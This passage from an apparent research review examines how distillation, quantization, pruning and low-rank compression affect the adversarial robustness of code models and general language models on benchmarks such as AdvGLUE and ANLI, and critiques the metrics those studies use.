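Some students smaller than the 22 MB one were more robust. Awal, Rochan and Roy (2025), in *A Metamorphic Testing Perspective on Knowledge Distillation for Language Models of Code*, attacked students from two other distillation methods, AVATAR and MORPH, on the same clone-detection data. ALERT succeeded on 16.9% of the teacher's correct answers, 48.6% of the AVATAR student's and 33.2% of the MORPH student's. AVATAR's published models are only 3 MB. The two studies trained their teachers on different amounts of data, but this is unlikely to explain the difference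 between the AVATAR student's 48.6% and the 22 MB student's 97.1%.

MORPH comes from Panichella (2025), in *Metamorphic-Based Many-Objective Distillation of LLMs for Code-related Tasks*, which compares it with AVATAR at nearly the same size. AVATAR searches for an architecture that is accurate and efficient, and MORPH adds robustness to renaming as a goal:

1. Ask ChatGPT-3.5 to replace the function and parameter names in every program with synonyms, and check the result with a parser.
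2. Distil the teacher into a sample of different architectures, and measure each student's accuracy and its "flips", the number of programs on which renaming changes its answer.
3. Fit two small models that predict accuracy and flips from the architecture and training settings.
4. Run an evolutionary search for settings with few flips, high accuracy, small size and little computation, using the predictions instead of training every candidate.
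5. Train the chosen student on original and renamed programs.

For a renamed program $x'$, the student's target is the teacher's answer to the original program $x$. With $H$ for cross-entropy and $T$ for temperature as before, the main term of the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(x,x')=T^2\,H\big(p^{\text{teacher}}(x;T),\;p^{\text{student}}(x';T)\big)$$

Goldblum and colleagues used the same idea for images. It lets the student ignore a renaming that would have fooled the teacher.

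| CodeBERT version | Size | Clone-detection accuracy | Flips out of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 499 MB | 96.1% | 32 |
| Original, also fine-tuned on renamed code | 499 MB | 96.4% | 29 |
| AVATAR | 3.0 MB | 89.6% | 129.5 |
| MORPH without renamed training code | 2.9 MB | 87.1% | 46 |
| MORPH | 2.9 MB | 96.4% | 34.5 |
| MORPH, larger version | 6 MB | 96.8% | 20 |

The figures for the 3 MB students are medians over repeated runs. At this size, MORPH removes nearly all of AVATAR's extra flips, so most of them came from the choice of architecture and training. Much of the improvement appears even without renamed training code, which suggests that architecture matters a good deal, although that version's results varied widely between runs. Size may still have some effect, since the 6 MB student has fewer flips than the 3 MB one.

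However, flips measure robustness to one fixed renaming, not to an attack that searches for names that fool the model. MORPH's student nearly matches its teacher on flips, but in the later study by Awal and colleagues, ALERT fooled the student about twice as often as the teacher. A model can also have a low flip count because it gives nearly every input the same answer. This is a concern for the vulnerability data in both studies, where even the original models were only about 61% accurate on a two-label task.

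Changes in training can also make full-size code models more robust. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2022), a training method called CREAM reduced ALERT's success against CodeBERT by 54% on defect detection and 55% on code classification. In *MoEKD*, Awal, Rochan and Roy (2026) distilled a student model from several specialised teachers instead of one. On vulnerability detection, *MoEKD* reports robustness gains of up to 35.8% over students made with methods such as Compressor and AVATAR.

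### Quantized models that write code

*Smaller = Weaker?* tested quantization on 12 models that generate code, with 350 million to 33 billion parameters. The researchers altered only the task description, by capitalising random letters, replacing random words with WordNet synonyms, or translating the description into German and back. They then checked whether the generated program passed its tests. For each comparison, they divided the original model's loss of accuracy by the quantized model's:

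$$\text{RRS}=\frac{A^{\text{original}}_{\text{clean}}-A^{\text{original}}_{\text{altered}}}{A^{\text{quantized}}_{\text{clean}}-A^{\text{quantized}}_{\text{altered}}}$$

A score above 1 means the quantized model lost less. The quantized model was more robust in 51.59% of the comparisons and the original in 42.86%, with no difference in the rest.

These percentages correspond to 65 wins, 54 losses and 7 ties. Coin tosses for the 119 decided comparisons would give 59.5 wins on average, with a standard deviation of about 5.5, so the lead could easily be chance. The comparisons also aren't independent, because two of the four test sets reuse the problems of the other two with more tests. The scores can exaggerate small differences too. One test set has only 164 problems, and a score of 5 there can mean that the original model lost five problems and the quantized model lost one.

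This nearly even result contradicts both the 2025 study's conclusion that quantization usually weakens code models and the idea that it usually strengthens them. The large apparent gains from quantizing BERT are also absent here. Random changes avoid two possible sources of error in those gains, since they involve no search that rounding could disrupt and don't reuse examples made for one model on another, though the models and tasks are different too. *Smaller = Weaker?* cites an earlier study by Wei and colleagues that also found quantized code generators about as robust as their originals.

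A second experiment in *Smaller = Weaker?* added random noise to the weights, and the quantized models usually withstood more of it. But the program added noise only to parameters that receive gradients. Weights stored at 8 or 4 bits normally don't, so most of the quantized weights may have had no noise added.

Later work on quantized code generators does not always alter the input. *Quantize with Confidence?* (2026) compares six 4-bit methods on prompts of different length and complexity, which tests how well they handle difficulty more than how well they withstand an attack.

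### Larger code models

Larger code generators aren't reliably more robust to altered task descriptions. In *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* (2025), InCoder lost 68% of its correct Java solutions at 6 billion parameters and 90% at 1 billion. CodeGen showed the opposite pattern, losing 68% at 6 billion and 45% at 2 billion.

Renaming variables can mislead models far larger than CodeBERT. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) tested whether models could predict the behaviour of short programs. Renaming variables lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 99.24% to about 76.4%. Gemini 3 Pro did equally well on the original programs but was more robust. The average loss across all models was only about 4%.

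In *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), confusing names cut the success rate of a GPT-5.6 Sol agent from 63.3% to 23.3%. An analyst can reverse much of this drop by generating meaningful names before the analysis. For classifiers such as CodeBERT, a simpler defence might work, namely renaming all local variables to `v1`, `v2` and so on, in order of appearance, before the program is given to the model. Copies that differ only in local names would then become identical, so attacks on those names would have no effect. The model would also lose any useful information in the names, which a compressed model might depend on more than its original does.

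## Compressed generative models on adversarial benchmarks

Most of the text classifiers discussed so far have fewer than 400 million parameters, while generative models such as Llama and Qwen have billions. Most of the BERT studies ran a new attack on every compressed model, whereas the studies below prompt compressed generative models with existing adversarial examples, mainly from AdvGLUE and its successor AdvGLUE++.

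### AdvGLUE and Adversarial NLI

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, combined 14 kinds of attack on five GLUE tasks: SST-2, QQP, MNLI, QNLI and RTE.

1. Run automatic attacks, including TextFooler and BERT-Attack, against three fine-tuned models: BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models.
2. Keep only examples that fool all three models, and drop those in which a word-level attack changed more than 15% of the words.
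3. Show each remaining example to five people. Keep it if at least four agree on a label and that label is the original one.
4. Add examples that need no such check, such as reviews with random web addresses attached and sentences that people wrote to fool a model.

The last group includes 193 items from Adversarial NLI (ANLI). In each of three rounds, ANLI's writers composed entailment items to fool a model, and between rounds the researchers strengthened the model by retraining it on those items.

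TextFooler fooled the three models on 61.5% of the MNLI items they had classified correctly, but only 1.55% survived the filtering. Wang and colleagues write in their abstract that around 90% of the generated examples change the meaning or mislead people. This figure overstates the problem, because automatic checks removed 60 to 80% of the examples before anyone read them. Of the rest, 30 to 40% failed because the annotators disagreed and 20 to 30% because they chose a different label. Because of this filtering, AdvGLUE avoids much of the uncertainty in direct attacks on MNLI about whether the attack changed the correct answer.

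The filter in step 2 makes AdvGLUE harder to use for comparing a model with its compressed version. BERT fails on every automatically generated word-level example by construction. But when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large again with a different random seed, it got 32 to 46% of these examples right, depending on the attack. A compressed BERT given any new training could score as well without being more robust.

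Damage from compression can also raise the score, as it did on PAWS. BERT-large averages 85.8 on GLUE but only 33.7 on AdvGLUE, and it does worse than random guessing on every AdvGLUE task. On SST-2, its AdvGLUE accuracy is 33.0%. If its accuracy on ordinary reviews were 93% and compression turned one answer in five into a coin toss, ordinary accuracy would fall to 84.4%, but AdvGLUE accuracy would rise to 36.4%. The ANLI items have the same problem, since all ten models in the study scored between 10 and 29%, below the 33% expected from guessing.

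AdvGLUE may also rank models differently than a direct attack does. In Zheng and colleagues' test, the defences FreeLB and InfoBERT roughly tripled BERT-base's accuracy on SST-2 under TextFooler. On AdvGLUE's TextFooler examples, neither defence improved RoBERTa-large's score, which was 56.5% without a defence, 52.0% with FreeLB and 55.5% with InfoBERT.

Wang and colleagues tested only full-size models, and nobody seems to have published an AdvGLUE score for DistilBERT. The AdvGLUE test set has 4,978 items but is not public, so *On the Robustness of ChatGPT* (2023) used the development set, which has only 78 QQP items. With so few items, a score near 50% has a standard error of 5.7 points.

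### Compression without retraining

In *Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024), Hong, Duan and colleagues compressed three models with 13 billion parameters each: Llama 2, its chat version, and Vicuna, a chat model based on the first Llama. Retraining models of this size is expensive, so they chose compression methods that need at most 128 sample texts.

All their pruned models have a 2:4 pattern, in which two of every four consecutive weights are zero. Graphics processors can skip zeros in this pattern, unlike the scattered zeros in most of the pruned BERT models. Besides magnitude pruning, Hong and colleagues used two other pruning methods:

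- Wanda multiplies the size of each weight by the size of the activations it receives, $|W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert X_j\rVert$, and removes the weights with the smallest products.
- SparseGPT adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the removed ones, much like the method Li, Lei and colleagues used on BERT.

The two quantization methods, GPTQ and AWQ, round only the weights. GPTQ rounds them in sequence and adjusts the remaining weights to offset the error so far. AWQ uses the activations to find the most important weights and rescales them before rounding, so they lose less precision.

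### Adversarial scores at 8, 4 and 3 bits

AdvGLUE++ covers SST-2, QQP and MNLI. Its word-level adversarial examples come from attacks on three generative models: Alpaca-7B, Vicuna-13B and StableVicuna-13B. Hong and colleagues measured clean performance with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Each cell shows the change in points from the uncompressed 13-billion-parameter model, first on MMLU and then on AdvGLUE++.

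| Version | Llama 2 | Llama 2 Chat | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWQ, 8 bits | +0.2, +0.2 | 0.0, 0.0 | −0.1, −0.2 |
| GPTQ, 8 bits | +0.1, +0.3 | 0.0, −0.3 | 0.0, +0.2 |
| Magnitude, 2:4 | −25.8, −2.6 | −19.2, +9.0 | −21.8, +7.4 |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | −18.1, +3.2 | −13.3, +3.1 | −15.2, +13.6 |
| Wanda, 2:4 | −21.0, −1.8 | −17.9, +2.4 | −19.0, +16.5 |
| Uncompressed 7-billion version | −9.8, −34.0 | −6.4, +9.1 | −4.9, +8.7 |

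The large gain from quantizing BERT to 8 bits doesn't recur here. Vicuna is the closest comparison because some of the adversarial examples came from it, just as the original BERT probably supplied those used on Neshaei and colleagues' quantized models. Yet quantizing Vicuna barely changed its score. One possible reason is that AWQ and GPTQ leave the activations at full precision, whereas Neshaei and colleagues rounded them too. If so, BERT's apparent robustness came from rounding the activations, not the weights. This is only a hint, because the models and tasks also differ in many other ways.

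Pruning raised the adversarial score in seven of nine cases while lowering MMLU by 13 to 26 points. Xu and colleagues saw a similar but much smaller effect when they pruned BERT's attention heads. The gains for Vicuna are suspect because the pruned model no longer makes exactly the errors that the attack exploited. This can't explain the gains for Llama 2 Chat, which wasn't used to generate the adversarial examples. Those gains may partly reflect changes in how often the model gives a usable answer, since Hong and colleagues count every reply outside the expected answers as wrong.

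MMLU also differs from the three tasks in AdvGLUE++. Without scores on the unaltered reviews and sentence pairs, readers cannot calculate an attack success rate or tell whether pruning changed robustness or ordinary accuracy on those tasks.

Hong and colleagues tested lower precision most closely on Llama 2 Chat. At 4 bits, it lost less than 5 points on AdvGLUE++ with either method. At 3 bits, the methods diverge:

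- With AWQ, MMLU fell by about 3 points. Adversarial accuracy fell slightly on MNLI and QQP but rose by nearly 10% on SST-2.
- With GPTQ, MMLU fell by about 8 points, and adversarial accuracy dropped substantially on all three tasks.

Serious losses therefore begin below 4 bits, and only with GPTQ. At least part of GPTQ's loss may have little to do with adversarial text. On MT-Bench, a conversation test scored from 1 to 10, the 3-bit GPTQ model got 2.89, compared with 7.00 for the original model and 6.42 for 3-bit AWQ. In a related test with restyled film reviews, the GPTQ model wrote "neg" or "pos", or nothing, where the prompt required "negative" or "positive".

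### Llama 3 and Qwen2.5

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) applied the same methods to newer models in *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs*. Their robustness score averages accuracy on AdvGLUE, noisy instructions and unfamiliar kinds of input. The table shows it alongside MMLU scores from *UNICOMP* by von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), who separately compressed the same two models.

| Model and compression | MMLU | Robustness average |
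|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 61.4% | 71.6% |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 28.3% | 56.8% |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 27.6% | 47.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 71.8% | 67.1% |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 55.6% | 53.4% |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 54.3% | 56.5% |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 70.8% | 67.7% |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 70.8% | 68.1% |

Quantizing Qwen2.5-7B to 4 bits again changes little. Pruning lowers the robustness average in all 18 of Lin and colleagues' comparisons, but it usually raised the AdvGLUE++ score in Hong and colleagues' study. These results may not conflict, because a gain on AdvGLUE could disappear when averaged with two other kinds of test. The average also stays fairly high even for models that perform poorly. The pruned Llama models score close to the 25% expected from guessing on MMLU, yet their robustness averages are still around 50%.

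*LLMCBench* (2024) combines robustness and truthfulness into one score. For each, it divides the compressed model's accuracy by the original's, then takes the root mean square of the two ratios. A model that gains 20% in robustness and loses 20% in truthfulness scores 1.02, slightly better than the 1.00 it would score with no change.

Smaller models tolerate 4-bit rounding less well, at least with AWQ, which lowered Lin and colleagues' robustness average from 62.4% to 53.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, from 59.4% to 54.2% for Llama-3.2-1B and from 66.4% to 58.8% for Llama-3.2-3B. With 4-bit GPTQ, the same models scored 62.2%, 56.2% and 67.2%. Even with 3-bit GPTQ, Qwen2.5-3B scored 68.7%, compared with 68.8% at full precision, so not every model compressed this way collapses as Llama 2 Chat did. By contrast, *Smaller = Weaker?* reports that code generators with 1 to 3 billion parameters generally became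 more robust after quantization.

Lin and colleagues also distilled Qwen2.5-7B into Qwen2.5-3B using Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers. The student's average robustness score rose from 68.8% to 69.9%. The teacher scored only 67.1%, so the student can't have improved just by copying a more robust model. Training on Alpaca without a teacher might have produced the same gain, but the study has no such control.

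*Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (2025) compared accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with accuracy on GSM-Plus, which contains altered versions of those problems. Quantization made little difference, while pruned models did much worse. These results are similar to those for quantized and pruned classifiers. Among uncompressed models, accuracy fell by 11.5 points for Llama-3.1-70B and by 16.4 for Llama-3.1-8B.

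ANLI is also used to test pruned generative models. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (2026) uses ANLI's three rounds to compare ways of removing whole layers from Llama-2-7B, and reports that its own method preserves accuracy better than the others. ANLI items have no unaltered originals to compare against, so the scores reflect both adversarial robustness and general entailment ability.

### Low-rank compression and the accuracy drop

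Low-rank factorization is another way to shrink a large model. It replaces a weight matrix $W$ of size $n\times m$ with the product of two thinner ones:

$$W\approx U\,(\Sigma V^\top),\qquad nm\;\rightarrow\;r(n+m)\ \text{parameters}$$

Here $r$ is the number of singular values kept. A 5,120 × 5,120 matrix has 26.2 million parameters, and keeping 1,280 singular values halves that.

Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025), in *Decomposed Trust*, cut Llama 2 13B to half its size with three versions of low-rank factorization. They measured robustness by how much accuracy dropped from GLUE to AdvGLUE++. The drop was often smaller after compression, and they conclude that low-rank factorization tends to improve robustness.

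Measuring robustness by the drop from clean to adversarial accuracy has the advantage of using the same tasks for both, but it favors models with lower clean accuracy. Suppose the original model scores 90% on clean text and 50% on adversarial text, and the compressed model scores 70% and 45%. The drop shrinks from 40 points to 25, although the compressed model is less accurate on both.

The choice of measure may also explain an apparent conflict about model size. Asante and colleagues found that the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 models generally had larger drops than the 7-billion-parameter ones, but in Hong and colleagues' test, the smaller base model scored 34 points lower on AdvGLUE++ than the larger one. Both findings can be true if the smaller base model also does badly on clean text. The smaller chat model scored 9.1 points higher than the larger one, though, so parameter count predicts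 robustness no more consistently here than it did for BERT.

### Prompted and fine-tuned models

A fine-tuned BERT can only output one of the task's labels, so every error is a wrong label. A prompted model can also misunderstand the instruction, refuse to answer or write the answer in the wrong form. Compression can make any of these failures more common, as it did for 3-bit Llama 2 Chat, and the benchmark then records them as a loss of robustness. Comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the permitted labels, instead of having it generate an answer, would remove most of this problem.

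Prompted models also haven't been trained on the task's examples the way BERT has. The shortcuts that HANS and PAWS test for come largely from those examples, so a prompted model may rely less on these shortcuts. A closer comparison with BERT would fine-tune Llama or Qwen on SST-2 or MNLI, compress it, and run TextFooler against each version.

Asante and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 models on other tasks (mathematics or programming) and found that this often increased the accuracy drop on AdvGLUE++. Further fine-tuning also made BERT easier to attack, both after head pruning and in most pairs of published models. However, the Llama result is weaker evidence than a rise in attack success rate would be, because the accuracy drop depends on clean accuracy.
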